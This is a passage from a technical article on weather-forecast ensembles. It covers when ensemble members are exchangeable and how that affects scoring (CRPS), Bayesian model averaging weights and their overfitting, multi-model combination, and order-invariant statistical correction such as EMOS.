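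However, the usual diagnostics can mislead. The outcome falls between two independent members a third of the time if they are exchangeable with it. It falls between the members of a correctly perturbed plus-minus pair half the time, so the rank histogram is domed and the ensemble looks too wide. The pair's expected fair CRPS is 0.33 instead of 0.56, which makes the pair look far better than it is. With 25 pairs, the outcome lies outside the ensemble in 1/26 of cases, almost the same as the 2/51 expected for 50 exchangeable members.

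Taking one member from each pair avoids these problems, because the selected members are exchangeable. The pairing also weakens during the forecast, because the atmosphere no longer responds to the disturbances in equal and opposite ways as they grow.

ECMWF derives each of its 50 perturbed members from a separate short forecast, so the part of a member's perturbation that comes from that forecast does not appear with the opposite sign in another member.

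### Members with fixed differences in physics

Courbariaux and colleagues give the Canadian ensemble as an example of members that are clearly not exchangeable, because different models produced the odd- and even-numbered members in the version they used. They suggest splitting such an ensemble into exchangeable parts and treating each part as a separate ensemble. If the model behind the odd-numbered members forecasts too much rain, knowing which members came from it is useful every day, and counting all the members equally treats that known error as spread.

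Canada's current ensemble instead perturbs its physical parameters at random, so no label needs to stand for a permanent version of the model.

The 20 members of COSMO-DE-EPS, Germany's former regional ensemble, combined four global models, which supplied the conditions at the edges of the regional domain, with five fixed settings of the regional model's physics. Grouping the members by global model gave four sub-ensembles of five, but the members of each sub-ensemble differed in their physics, so they were only approximately exchangeable. Each physics setting also appeared in all four groups, so a member may have resembled the three others with the same physics as well as the four others driven by the same global model.

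The German weather service replaced the COSMO-DE model in 2018 and moved to a different regional model, ICON-D2, in 2021. The COSMO-DE ensemble is still useful for research, including tests of neural networks that correct forecasts.

Forecast centres pool members with different physics settings because this can widen an ensemble that is too narrow. Pooling works best when different settings are right on different days. If one setting is always 1 °C too warm and another always 1 °C too cold, the pooled ensemble's average spread may be larger and seem better, but the ensemble will be too wide on calm days.

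### Runs from successive start times

In a time-lagged ensemble, the older runs started from less recent information, so members from the newest run are more accurate on average. A member's label is therefore informative about its likely accuracy. The Met Office accepts the difference in accuracy to get a larger ensemble.

One can calculate when the exchange is worthwhile. Suppose a new run and an older run each have n members and each is calibrated, although the older one is less sharp. Let q be the older run's expected CRPS divided by the newer one's, for ensembles of unlimited size. Pooling all 2n members with equal weight improves on the n newest members if

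q < (n + 3)/(n + 1).

With three members in each run, the older run can still help if its CRPS is up to 50% higher than the newer run's. The limit falls to 10.5% with 18 members and 4% with 50. The Met Office's UK ensemble gets only three new members an hour, and a run that started an hour earlier is unlikely to be 50% worse, so combining it with the newest run makes sense. A centre that already has 50 new members has much less to gain.

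The pooled ensemble is too wide if both runs were calibrated beforehand. For example, if the error variance is 1 for the newer run and 1.2 for the older one, the pooled ensemble has an average variance of 1.15, but the squared error of its mean is only 1.05. Its spread is therefore about 5% too large. With 18 members in each run, pooling still slightly lowers the CRPS, because the reduction in sampling error from the extra members lowers it more than the excess width raises it.

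The same problem arises more generally, because a weighted average of distinct calibrated probability forecasts is never itself calibrated, as Roopesh Ranjan and Tilmann Gneiting proved in 2010. But if the separate runs have too little spread, the extra spread from combining them can improve the forecast. This extra spread varies from day to day, since successive runs differ little when the forecast is stable and much more when new observations have changed it.

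Researchers also use lagged ensembles to test a model without designing perturbations. *Huge Ensembles Part I* started forecasts from nine adjacent times to compare learned models with 48 million, 218 million and 1.1 billion weights. For temperature at 850 hPa, the ratio of spread to error was closest to 1 for the largest model. The comparison helped the team choose a network whose forecasts diverge realistically, but did not require the nine members to be equally accurate.

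### Ensembles of several models

Members from different models can have different biases, spreads and error patterns. NOAA's HGEFS pools 31 members from a physics-based ensemble with 31 from a learned one, so weighting all members equally gives each system half the weight. If NOAA ran 310 learned members because they take little compute, the same weighting would give the learned system 91%, even if it was no more accurate than before.

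Pooling models can help when each model's forecasts are overconfident. *Huge Ensembles Part I* tested this with 29 checkpoints, which are copies of the same neural network that were each trained from scratch. They were trained on the same past weather data, but their forecasts differ somewhat. The team chose 29 because the spread at day 5 stopped growing appreciably at about that number.

They then compared three ensembles, starting one forecast a week in 2018:

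| Checkpoints | Starting states | Members | Spread compared with error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 | Unperturbed | 29 | Too narrow early in the forecast |
| 1 | 29 plus-minus pairs | 58 | Too narrow at days 3–5 |
| 29 | One plus-minus pair per checkpoint | 58 | Closer to the correct ratio at longer lead times |

The second and third ensembles have the same number of members, so ensemble size can't explain the difference between them. Using several checkpoints instead of one increased the spread. But the comparison does not separate the spread caused by permanent biases from the spread caused by differences that varied with the weather. Permanent biases would also improve the average ratio, and a forecaster could remove them instead of counting them as uncertainty.

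Combining models does not remove errors they share. Courbariaux and colleagues examined three-day precipitation forecasts for a river basin in Quebec in 2014 and found that the Canadian, American and European ensembles were all biased and too narrow. They note that raw combinations of ensembles may be more reliable than the individual ensembles but still lack calibration. If every model is 2 mm too wet, pooling them leaves the average 2 mm too wet and adds spread only where the models disagree.

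### The exchangeability ratio in Huge Ensembles

The 7,424-member ensemble contains 256 starting states for each of the 29 checkpoints. Mahesh and colleagues wanted to know whether a forecast at day 10 still carried a recognisable signature of its checkpoint. They took each member's average over the world's land and wrote member j of checkpoint i as

X_ij ~ N(m_i, τ²), with m_i ~ N(m, σ²).

Here m_i is the mean for checkpoint i, τ is the standard deviation of members within a checkpoint, and σ is the standard deviation of these means. The exchangeability ratio is R = σ/τ. The study calculates it for temperature near the surface and at 850 hPa, water vapour, 500 hPa height and near-surface wind. It averages each ratio over 92 start dates in summer 2023 and interprets a value below 1 as implying exchangeability.

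A ratio below 1 means that the checkpoints differ less from one another than members of a single checkpoint do. This is a much weaker property than exchangeability. Under the study's model, two members of the same checkpoint have a correlation of R²/(1 + R²) on a given day, while members of different checkpoints have a correlation of zero, so all the members are exchangeable only if R is zero.

In the earlier example, the two groups have means 2 °C apart and standard deviations of 1 °C. If σ is defined as the distance of each mean from their midpoint, it is also 1 °C, so the ratio is 1. This puts the groups on the boundary of the study's criterion, but pooling them could still worsen the CRPS by 43%.

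Even small ratios matter for the ensemble's effective size. The next table gives the number of independent draws that would estimate the mean equally well, if the checkpoints are a random sample of all those the team might have trained and members within a checkpoint are independent:

| Ratio R | Variance due to checkpoints | Effective size with 58 members | Effective size with 7,424 members |
|---|---|---|---|
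| 0.1 | 1% | 57 | 2,106 |
| 0.2 | 4% | 56 | 687 |
| 0.5 | 20% | 48 | 143 |
| 1 | 50% | 39 | 58 |

Both ensembles contain 29 checkpoints, so adding starting states cannot reduce the error that comes from having only 29. With a ratio of 0.5, increasing the ensemble from 58 to 7,424 members only triples its effective size for this purpose. The additional members are still useful for exploring rare events that these checkpoints can produce.

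The ratio also does not capture several kinds of difference. A checkpoint that is too warm in Siberia and too cold in Brazil may have the right average over land. The model gives every checkpoint the same variance, so it ignores differences in spread. R is averaged over the start dates, so it does not show whether checkpoint 7 is always the warmest or whether the warmest checkpoint changes from date to date. A forecaster could use the label to correct future forecasts only in the first case.

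The team trained the 29 checkpoints in the same way from different random starting weights, so the checkpoints are exchangeable as whole blocks before anyone examines their forecasts. Their labels could become informative after a season of forecasts, as with any fixed versions of a model.

The ratio does not use the outcome, so it can't show whether the outcome behaves like another member. The study's record of missed warm events gives some evidence on whether it does. In 3.5% of cases with above-normal temperatures, no member of ECMWF's physics-based ensemble was as warm as the analysis. The 7,424-member ensemble captured most of these events, but in another 0.32% of cases it missed warmth that the ECMWF ensemble had captured.

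If the outcome were exchangeable with all 7,424 members, it would exceed them all in 0.013% of all cases, or about 0.03% of the warm ones. The actual rate was at least ten times higher. Mahesh and colleagues suggest that a bias in the ensemble mean may have caused some of these misses. More members from the same checkpoints would do little to correct such a bias.

### Predicting the score of a partially exchangeable ensemble

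A centre can estimate how a multi-model ensemble would score without running all its members. In *Predictive verification for the design of partially exchangeable multi-model ensembles*, Ben Bouallègue and colleagues extend the earlier correction for ensemble size to several models. They do not require the models to be exchangeable with one another. Their method needs only two conditions on average distances:

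- The expected distance between a member and the outcome depends only on which model produced the member.
- The expected distance between two different members depends only on which models produced them.

These distances must also stay the same when the centre adds more members. Let A_i be the expected distance between a member of model i and the outcome, and Δ_ij the expected distance between different members from models i and j. If model i has M_i members and a total weight of w_i, the expected CRPS is

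Σᵢ wᵢAᵢ − ½ ΣᵢΣⱼ wᵢwⱼΔᵢⱼ + ½ Σᵢ wᵢ²Δᵢᵢ/Mᵢ.

The last term is the penalty for having a finite number of members. The distances A and Δ don't depend on ensemble size, so a researcher can estimate them from a few members of each model and then insert any M_i. If all members have equal weight, w_i is model i's share of the total number of members.

Ben Bouallègue and colleagues tested the method on ECMWF's physics-based model at two resolutions, with 50 members at a grid spacing of about 18 km and 200 at about 29 km. Each 18 km member needed roughly four times as much computing as a 29 km member. The forecasts covered June to August 2016, and the outcomes were temperatures measured at weather stations in the northern hemisphere.

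They compared 50 fine members with four combinations that required the same total amount of computation: 40 fine and 40 coarse, 20 fine and 120 coarse, 10 fine and 160 coarse, and 200 coarse members alone. For each combination and each lead time from 1 to 15 days, they calculated the actual difference in CRPS from the 50 fine members. They then predicted this difference using only eight members of each kind.

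The 60 predicted differences had a correlation of 0.99 with the actual ones and required about a tenth of the computation. Predictions from two members of each kind still had a correlation above 0.9, but they were less certain. The full ensembles gave statistically significant differences in 85% of cases, compared with 83% for the eight-member subsets and 57% for the two-member subsets. For the eight-member method, the correlation was 0.97 for wind and 0.87 for precipitation.

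Testing fewer days was a less effective way to save computing time. At around a tenth of the original computing time, the predicted and actual differences had a rank correlation below 0.8, compared with 0.88 for the eight-member method. Rank correlation measures how well the predictions put the differences in the right order.

The method let the team examine combinations they had not originally planned. For temperature at day 5, the best ensemble using the same computing resources had 45 fine-resolution and 20 coarse-resolution members. Even with no limit on computing, 50 fine and 25 coarse members scored better than 50 fine and 200 coarse ones, because the 200 coarse members had too much weight in the pool. Fitting a separate weight for each resolution could make many other combinations almost as good as the best.

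These results come from one summer and two versions of the same model. The method should work for unrelated models if the distance conditions hold, but the team expects more difficulty with members with fixed differences in physics. Such members can have different biases, so a small subset may not represent the rest.

In a further experiment, each model's members were exchangeable among themselves, but the combined ensemble did not meet the conditions. Each fine member had the same initial perturbation as one coarse member. These matched members were closer together than other fine–coarse pairs, and the predicted CRPS of a 40 + 40 ensemble was clearly biased for the first six days.

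The bias comes from the small subset. Half of all fine–coarse pairs are matched when there are two members of each kind, but only one in 40 is matched when there are 40 of each. The subset therefore underestimates the average distance between fine and coarse members, which makes the larger ensemble's predicted score too high.

### Tests for differences between members

Courbariaux and colleagues check members' ranks with a chi-squared test. In a 20-member ensemble with a year of daily forecasts, each member should take each rank about 18 times. For each member, the test squares the difference between the actual and expected counts at each rank, divides it by the expected count, and adds up the results. It then checks whether the total is larger than chance would explain.

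This test would easily detect a control that stays near the middle, or a member that is always among the warmest. It would not detect plus-minus pairs, because every member has the same role and takes every rank equally often. It would also miss members that swap their biases during the year in a way that evens out their total counts.

The two distance conditions provide another check. For 50 members from one model, a researcher can compare the 50 average distances from the outcome and the 1,225 average distances between pairs. Early in the forecast, plus-minus partners would stand out as too far apart, and members with shared perturbations as too close together. But if one group is more accurate in winter and another in summer, their annual averages may be equal, and the check would miss the difference. This would not affect predictions of an annual CRPS, but a forecaster using the ensemble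 in January would still benefit from knowing which members belong to which group.

Analysis of variance is more sensitive than the exchangeability ratio to differences in group means. It compares the variance of the group means with the variance that random differences between members would produce. With 29 checkpoints, 256 independent members each and R = 0.1, the expected test statistic is about 3.6, and a value above 1.5 is significant at the 5% level. The test would therefore usually reject exchangeability using a single day's forecasts, even though differences between checkpoints account for only 1% of the variance. With an ensemble this large, the size of a difference is more informative than its statistical significance.

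Weather persistence complicates all these tests. Ten consecutive days under the same high-pressure system provide less evidence than ten unrelated days, so a test that treats them as independent will find differences too often. Testing 20 members separately at the 5% level also produces one false alarm on average when all 20 are exchangeable.

The fair CRPS is a poor way to detect a single unusual member. Suppose all members but one are independent draws from the outcome's distribution on each day, and the other always predicts 40 °C. This faulty member's expected distance from the outcome equals its expected distance from any other member. The two distances cancel in the fair CRPS, so the expected score is exactly what it would be without the faulty member. The plain CRPS does get worse, and counting how often each member takes each rank would reveal the fault within days.

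## Equal, grouped and individual weights for members

A forecaster can give more weight to the members they believe are better, but has to estimate the weights from past forecasts. With 16 members and 40 days of data, the estimates can be so noisy that equal weights would work better. Meteorologists argued about this problem in 2007, after a Canadian team applied Bayesian model averaging (BMA).

### A mixture of curves around the members

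Adrian Raftery and colleagues brought BMA to weather ensembles in 2005. The method corrects each member for bias, draws a probability curve around the corrected value, and takes a weighted average of the curves:

p(y) = Σᵢ wᵢ gᵢ(y | xᵢ).

Here p is the predictive density for the outcome y, gᵢ is the curve for member i, and the weights wᵢ are non-negative and sum to 1. For temperature, gᵢ is usually a Gaussian with mean aᵢ + bᵢxᵢ and a standard deviation σ that all members share. For rainfall, gᵢ combines a probability of no rain with a skewed distribution of amounts. In *Calibrating Multimodel Forecast Ensembles with Exchangeable and Missing Members*, Fraley, Raftery and Gneiting (2010) interpret gᵢ as the distribution of the outcome if member i is the best forecast, so wᵢ is the probability that member i is best.

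With equal weights, no bias correction and a σ near zero, the mixture is close to the pooled empirical distribution. A larger σ smooths the forecast and extends it beyond the most extreme members. *Probabilistic temperature forecasting with statistical calibration in Hungary* (2013) gives an example from Debrecen on 24 November 2010, when the members covered a range of 3.3 °C but were all colder than the observed temperature. A Gaussian mixture still gives such an outcome some probability.

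The variance of the mixture is the weighted variance of the corrected members plus σ², so the curves can only widen the forecast. Stephen Jewson criticises an early version of BMA for this in *Probabilistic forecasting of temperature* (2004). If the members are statistically identical, they share one weight and one σ, and that single σ has to set the average uncertainty, its day-to-day variation and the smoothness of the curve. An ensemble that is already too wide would need a negative σ², which is impossible. Jewson also objects that the early version doesn't pull the ensemble mean towards the long-term average, but later versions can do this through the slope bᵢ.

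Bishop and Shanley (2008), in *Bayesian model averaging's problematic treatment of extreme weather*, used idealised experiments to show that methods of this kind tend to give unreliable probabilities for weather that is extreme for the local climate. A curve centred on an exceptionally warm member gives warmer and cooler outcomes equal probability, although the outcome is usually closer to normal than that member.

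### How the fitting algorithm sets the weights

BMA chooses the weights and σ that give past outcomes the highest likelihood, which is the product of the densities that the mixture would have assigned to them. There is generally no formula for the best values, so forecasters use the expectation–maximisation (EM) algorithm, which repeats two steps:

1. For each past case, calculate the probability that each member was the best forecast, given the current weights and σ. For member i this is zᵢ = wᵢgᵢ(y) / Σⱼ wⱼgⱼ(y).
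2. Set each weight to the member's average z over all cases. Set σ² to the average squared error of the corrected members, weighted by z.

Suppose two corrected members predict 15 and 18 °C on a day when the outcome is 16 °C, and 12 and 11 °C on a day when it is 11 °C. The algorithm starts with equal weights and σ = 1. Member 1 gets a z of 0.82 on the first day and 0.38 on the second. Its new weight is the average of the two, 0.60, which leaves 0.40 for member 2. The new σ is 0.98. The algorithm then repeats both steps until the log-likelihood changes by less than a chosen cutoff.

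Together, the two steps multiply wᵢ in each round by the average of gᵢ(y)/p(y), the density that member i's curve gave to the outcome relative to that of the whole mixture. Weights can therefore collapse: if the average stays at 0.9, only 0.5% of the original weight remains after 50 rounds. A member can lose this much weight through bad luck in a short training period. Stopping early keeps the weights closer to their starting values, which are normally equal, so the choice of cutoff affects the forecast.

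### One weight for each exchangeable group

Members that differ only by random perturbations should have the same weight and the same curve. If group k contains M_k exchangeable members, Fraley and colleagues write the mixture as

p(y) = Σₖ wₖ Σⱼ gₖ(y | xₖⱼ), with Σₖ Mₖwₖ = 1.

The first step of the algorithm stays the same. In the second, each member's weight is the average z across its group. For example, if three perturbed members have average z values of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1 and the control has 0.2, each perturbed member gets a weight of 0.27 and the control keeps 0.2. Fraley and colleagues also combine the group's past forecasts to fit one bias correction for all its members.

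The forecaster still has to choose the groups. The Hungarian ensemble had a control and five plus-minus pairs, with odd numbers for the plus members and even numbers for the minus members. The temperature study and *Probabilistic wind speed forecasting in Hungary* (2012) both consider two options. The first puts the control in one group and all the perturbed members in another, and the second splits the perturbed members into odd and even groups. If the sign of a perturbation is arbitrary, odd members should be no better than even ones, and the third group only adds another weight to estimate. Splitting them makes sense if, for instance, adding the perturbation regularly produces warmer forecasts than subtracting it.

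### Sixteen separate weights in Canada

Wilson, Beauregard and colleagues (2007) gave every member its own weight in *Calibrated Surface Temperature Forecasts from the Canadian Ensemble Prediction System*. Eight of the ensemble's 16 members came from versions of an older model and eight from versions of a newer one, with differences in their physics. The team used forecasts for 21 Canadian weather stations from September 2003 to September 2004, and fitted the weights separately for each station and each lead time from one to ten days. They refitted the weights every day to the most recent 25 to 80 days and applied them to the next forecast.

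At a given lead time, up to 75% of the roughly 120,000 weights were small, and up to about 500 were near 1. In a four-day forecast for Edmonton, only three of the 16 members had any significant weight. The weights at Montreal sometimes changed a lot from one day to the next, even though the two 40-day training periods shared 39 days. But when Wilson and colleagues averaged the weights over all stations and the whole year, the averages for the 16 members were almost equal.

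BMA still improved the forecasts. Subtracting each member's average error lowered the CRPS by about 0.2 °C, and applying BMA afterwards lowered it by about 0.2 °C more. The rank histograms also became much flatter, although some lack of spread remained. Giving each member its own σ as well as its own weight did not improve the forecasts and slightly worsened calibration.

Wilson and colleagues attributed the small weights mainly to collinearity, or high correlation between the members' forecasts. If two members make nearly the same forecasts, the algorithm can give almost all their joint weight to the one that happened to do slightly better. The team also suspected that the weights were overfitted to accidents of the training data, and tested this by raising the algorithm's cutoff from 0.0001 to 0.01. This spread the weights more evenly and improved the CRPS by about 0.05 °C on average. But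 they kept the original cutoff for their main results because most weights were still near zero and the looser cutoff had undesirable effects at longer lead times.

### Hamill's test with 14 similar members

Thomas Hamill, in *Comments on “Calibrated Surface Temperature Forecasts from the Canadian Ensemble Prediction System”* (2007), argued that overfitting was the main problem. To show this, Hamill used an ensemble whose correct weights were known to be equal. It came from a single version of the American global model, run daily from 1979 onwards with a control and seven plus-minus pairs. Hamill removed the control because it was slightly more accurate, leaving 14 perturbed members.

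Members perturbed in plus-minus pairs aren't fully exchangeable, but swapping partners or whole pairs can still move any member into any other's place. Averaging a weighting rule over these swaps alone makes the weights equal, so the earlier argument for ignoring uninformative labels still applies.

Hamill forecast the temperature at 850 hPa four days ahead for one grid point near Montreal, using 8,355 cases. He trained one version of BMA on the previous 40 days and the other on the 91 days around the forecast date in each of 22 other years. The skill score below compares the CRPS with that of the long-term distribution, so 0 means no improvement and 1 means a perfect forecast.

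| Training data | Equal weights | Separate weights |
|---|---|---|
| 40 days | 0.38 | 0.35 |
| 22 years × 91 days | 0.410 | 0.410 |

With 40 days of training data, separate weights made the CRPS about 5% worse. As the algorithm ran longer, the likelihood of the training outcomes increased but the likelihood of new outcomes decreased, as expected from overfitting. With 22 years of data, the weights stayed nearly equal without any constraint.

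Even with equal weights, the longer training period improved the CRPS by about another 5%. Equal weights therefore removed only part of the error caused by limited training data, because the forecaster still has to estimate the bias correction and σ.

Hamill also changed the bias correction, correcting the ensemble mean and keeping each member's deviation from it instead of fitting a separate regression to each member. Suppose the members are exchangeable with the outcome, and any two of these variables have a correlation of 0.6. A regression on one member has a slope of 0.6, so correcting every member this way shrinks the ensemble mean's departure from normal to 60% of its original size. If the ensemble is large, its mean needs almost no correction. Fitting one regression to a whole exchangeable group gives the same slope, so sharing parameters doesn't solve this problem. The problem mattered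 little in the Canadian forecasts with 40 training days, however, where BMA had almost the same CRPS whether Wilson and colleagues first used regressions or only subtracted the average errors.

For members that do differ, Hamill suggested weights proportional to 1/sᵢ², where sᵢ is a member's typical error after bias correction. Members with errors of 2.0 and 2.2 °C would get weights of 0.55 and 0.45. These weights ignore correlations between members, but if two forecasts are nearly the same, splitting their combined weight differently hardly changes the mixture.

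### How far the test applies to the Canadian ensemble

Wilson and colleagues replied to Hamill's comment in the same journal. According to Fraley and colleagues, the reply described how to constrain BMA to give exchangeable members equal weights and equal bias corrections, and reported results for plausible groupings of members within one ensemble.

The original Canadian study certainly also risked overfitting, since it estimated 16 weights from no more than 80 days at a single station. Stopping the algorithm early improved the results, which also suggests overfitting. But Hamill's result can't show that equal weights were best for the Canadian ensemble, whose members had lasting differences in physics that might have been worth learning. The members of Hamill's ensemble had no lasting differences, so separate weights could only add noise.

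The nearly equal yearly averages suggest that no member was much better everywhere, but they could hide local differences, such as one member being best in Vancouver and another in Montreal. Members from the newer model also received much more weight in summer at the shortest lead times. A compromise would have been to give all eight members of each model the same weight, which leaves one free number to estimate, the newer model's share of the total, instead of 15.

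### Eighty exchangeable members and eight different ones

Fraley and colleagues tested shared weights on a combination of two regional ensembles from the University of Washington. The first had eight distinguishable members, each driven by a different global model. The second had 80 exchangeable members from an ensemble Kalman filter. The researchers forecast near-surface temperatures 24 hours ahead in the Pacific Northwest during 2007, fitting BMA to the most recent 30 days of data pooled from up to 590 stations.

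| Ensemble | Raw CRPS (°C) | CRPS after BMA (°C) |
|---|---|---|
| 8 distinguishable members | 1.96 | 1.55 |
| 80 exchangeable members | 2.84 | 1.76 |
| All 88, shared weight for the 80 | 2.64 | 1.48 |
| All 88, separate weights | 2.64 | 1.48 |

In the raw combination, the weaker ensemble supplied 91% of the members, so the pooled forecast was much worse than the one from the eight distinguishable members alone. After BMA, the combination was better than either ensemble. Fraley and colleagues did not test a version that corrected all 88 members and then weighted them equally, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the weights.

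Treating the 80 members as exchangeable reduced the number of different weights from 88 to 9 but left the CRPS at 1.48 °C. At first sight this contradicts Hamill's result for 40 days. The amount of training data is one obvious difference:

| Experiment | Past cases per fit | Separate weights | Cases per weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson and colleagues, 40 days | 40 | 16 | 2.5 |
| Hamill, 40 days | 40 | 14 | 3 |
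| Hamill, 22 years | 2,002 | 14 | 143 |
| Fraley and colleagues, 30 days | About 14,000 | 88 | About 160 |

The last row overstates the amount of information, because one weather system can cause similar errors at hundreds of stations on the same day. When Fraley and colleagues weighted the 80 members separately, the weights still varied noisily over time. With enough data, they should have become nearly equal, as they did in Hamill's 22-year test.

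The total weight of the 80 members, however, was nearly the same with and without the constraint, as were the individual weights of the eight distinguishable members. If two members were exact copies, the data could determine their combined weight but not how to divide it, because any division would give the same forecast. The 80 members weren't exact copies, but they were evidently similar enough that the division had little effect on the forecast.

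A simple calculation shows how little it can matter. Suppose that, after correction, exchangeable members scatter around their common mean on each day like independent Gaussian draws with standard deviation s, and BMA puts a Gaussian curve with standard deviation σ around each. For any fixed weights, the members' weights add

[(√(σ² + s²) − σ) / √π] Σᵢ wᵢ²

to the expected CRPS. With s = 1 °C and σ = 2 °C, the factor in square brackets is 0.13 °C. Spreading the weight over all 80 members instead of only ten then improves the CRPS by 0.012 °C. If the group holds half of the total weight, the improvement is only 0.003 °C, which would usually disappear when rounding to two decimals.

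The loss grows when the members lie further apart relative to σ. With s and σ both 1 °C, putting all the weight on three of 14 members would make the CRPS about 7% worse than weighting all 14 equally. Hamill's correction preserved the members' original deviations, which may be another reason the noisy weights did visible damage there.

Shared weights have practical advantages even when they don't improve the score. Fraley and colleagues found that fitting 88 separate weights took considerably more computation than fitting shared ones. A shared weight can also be applied to a new member with no forecast history.

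When members are missing, Fraley and colleagues recommend dropping them from the mixture and rescaling the remaining weights to add up to 1. In their tests on the eight distinguishable members, this worked about as well as more complicated methods. But if an exchangeable group held 50% of the weight and half its members were missing, the same rule would reduce the group's share to 33%, even though the remaining members might carry almost the same information. Since the data determine the group's total weight much better than the individual weights, it would probably be better to keep the total and divide it among the available members.

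### A hidden state instead of mixture weights

BMA treats the members as competing candidates for the best forecast. Courbariaux and colleagues instead treat them as noisy versions of one hidden state. Their Exchangeable Gamma Normal model resembles the signal-and-noise model that Siegert and colleagues used for seasonal forecasts, but it allows several ensembles and lets the noise level change from day to day. For day t, the outcome and member k of ensemble e are

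y_t = a₀ + Z_t + ε_t

x_t,e,k = a_e + b_e Z_t + c_e η_t,e,k

The hidden state Z_t has variance λω_t². The noise terms ε and η are independent and Gaussian, each with variance ω_t². The inverse of ω_t² follows a gamma distribution, which gives the model its name. Each ensemble has only three parameters: a_e for its offset, b_e for its response to the hidden state, and c_e for the scatter of its members. With three ensembles and 90 members, the model has 13 parameters, whereas an unrestricted covariance matrix for the members and the outcome would have 4,186.

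The predictive distribution is a Student distribution, a bell curve with heavier tails than a Gaussian. Its centre depends on the ensemble means, and each member's influence is proportional to b_e/c_e². Its width depends on how far apart the members lie, within and between ensembles. The calculation does not use member labels within an ensemble. If half the members are near 14 °C and half near 18 °C, BMA with narrow curves gives two peaks, but this model gives one peak between them. That makes sense if the members scatter around a common state, but less sense if the atmosphere is likely to follow one of two distinct paths.

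Courbariaux and colleagues applied the model to five river basins in Quebec, using 20 Canadian, 20 American and 50 European members. They estimated the parameters from 2013 data and tested forecasts one to nine days ahead in 2014. For maximum temperature, correcting and combining the ensembles reduced the CRPS by at least 0.5 °C compared with a single raw ensemble. The Canadian and American ensembles together supplied 44% of the members but had at most 35% of the total influence, so a European member counted on average at least about 1.5 times as much as a Canadian or American one.

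Correction did not always improve the forecasts. In one basin, the corrected combination was worse than the raw one for the first two days, possibly because the winter of 2014 was much colder than that of 2013. For daily rainfall in the Manic 2 basin, the rank histogram became flatter but the CRPS did not improve significantly. Correcting the combined ensembles improved forecasts of nine-day rainfall totals in only three of the five basins.

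Courbariaux and colleagues also applied the model to Canadian temperature forecasts that did not meet its assumptions. For rainfall, the odd and even members formed two groups that passed the rank test for exchangeability. For temperature, they found no suitable groups and treated all 20 members as exchangeable. Correction still improved the Canadian forecasts in most cases, so shared parameters can be useful even when exchangeability is only a rough approximation.

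A more serious limitation is that all the ensembles share one hidden state. If one centre's analysis is too warm on a given day, all 50 of its members may have the same error, but the model treats their deviations as independent and can give their average too much weight. Courbariaux and colleagues did not test BMA on the same data, so their results don't show which approach is better for combining ensembles.

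### When shared weights improve the forecast

If member labels are uninformative, separate weights can't improve the forecast on average, and estimating them from a few dozen cases can make it noticeably worse. Sharing one weight among members mainly saves computation when there are thousands of varied past cases, or when the corrected members are so close together relative to σ that the division of weight hardly matters.

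If members differ, the choice of weights depends on how accurately the forecaster can estimate the difference. The expected CRPS of a mixture is a quadratic function of its weights, so a weight that differs from its best value by d worsens the score in proportion to d². Suppose the best share for the newer Canadian model in summer was 0.6. Equal weights would always be off by 0.1, so an estimated share would do better on average only if its typical error was smaller than 0.1. Data from one station over 40 days may not be enough for that, but data from many stations over several summers might be.

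This favours giving separate weights to groups that have a known reason to differ, and the same weight to every member within a group. In a time-lagged ensemble, for example, members with different start times form such groups. *A Practical Probabilistic Benchmark for AI Weather Models* (2024) uses BMA weights to compare the spread and error of lagged forecasts. For the Met Office's UK ensemble, using one weight per start time would mean estimating five free weights instead of 17.

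## Statistical correction that ignores member order

Instead of weighting the members, a forecaster can fit a function that takes the whole ensemble and returns a corrected predictive distribution. If the labels are uninformative, the best such function gives the same forecast for every ordering of the members, by the averaging argument used earlier for equal weights. A regression or neural network that takes members in file order doesn't do this automatically, because it has separate coefficients for each column, and chance patterns in the training data will make those coefficients differ.

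### What a model can learn from file order

Suppose 20 members and the outcome are jointly Gaussian, and the labels are uninformative. The best forecast of the outcome then depends only on the ensemble mean. A regression with one slope per member could produce exactly this forecast if all the slopes were equal, but it has to estimate 20 slopes instead of one. With n independent past cases and k slopes, the expected squared error of a new forecast is the lowest achievable error multiplied by

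(1 + 1/n)(n − 2)/(n − k − 2).

The table gives the excess over the lowest achievable error:

| Past cases | One slope, for the ensemble mean | 20 slopes, one per member |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 5% | 116% |
| 365 | 0.6% | 6.1% |
| 2,191 (six years) | 0.1% | 1.0% |

Six years of data make the label effects nearly harmless in this regression, but neural networks usually have many more inputs. Schulz and Lerch (2021), in *Machine learning methods for postprocessing ensemble forecasts of wind gusts*, had forecasts of 61 weather variables from each of 20 members. Feeding in every member separately would give 1,220 inputs, so a first layer of 100 units would need 122,000 weights, compared with 6,100 if only the ensemble means were used.

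A network can also learn a real pattern in the order of the members that later stops holding. If the control always comes first in the training data, the network may learn to rely on the first column. Its forecasts will then get worse if the centre moves the control to the end, although the ensemble hasn't changed.

*Learning Probabilistic Filters with Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (2026), a paper on data assimilation, points out that a model that treats an ensemble as a matrix, with members as columns, works for only one ensemble size, and that its designer has to enforce invariance to order by hand. The designer could shuffle the columns each time a case is used in training, but 20 members have 2.4 × 10¹⁸ possible orders, so the network would learn to ignore order only approximately. The usual remedies remove the order before the fitting starts.

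### EMOS uses a mean and a variance

Ensemble model output statistics (EMOS), which Gneiting and colleagues introduced in 2005, can summarise the ensemble with just two numbers. In the version that Wilks and Hamill (2007), in *Comparison of Ensemble-MOS Methods Using GFS Reforecasts*, applied to temperature, the predictive distribution is

y ~ N(a + b x̄, c + d s²),

where x̄ is the ensemble mean and s² the ensemble variance. The coefficients a and b correct the mean, c adds uncertainty that is the same every day, and d controls how strongly the forecast responds to changes in the ensemble's spread. Reordering the members changes neither x̄ nor s², so it can't change the forecast.

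The fitting procedure chooses the four coefficients that give the lowest average CRPS over past cases. For a Gaussian forecast with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the CRPS has an exact formula:

CRPS = σ[z(2Φ(z) − 1) + 2φ(z) − 1/√π], with z = (y − μ)/σ.

Here Φ and φ are the standard Gaussian distribution function and density. The five temperatures from earlier, 14, 15, 17, 18 and 21 °C, have a mean of 17 and a variance of 7.5. If past data gave a = 1, b = 0.9, c = 1 and d = 1.2, the EMOS forecast would be a Gaussian with mean 16.3 °C and variance 10. An outcome of 16 °C would then score 0.75, compared with 0.84 for the pooled empirical distribution. EMOS would also give about a 7% chance of a temperature above 21 °C, whereas counting members gives zero.

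Unlike the BMA mixture, EMOS can make a forecast narrower than the ensemble. It can therefore correct the ensemble that Dirkson and Buehner simulated, whose members varied far too much even though its rank histogram was flat. With the covariances from that simulation, the best slope b is 0.54, and the standard deviation of the forecast falls from 0.84 to 0.15.

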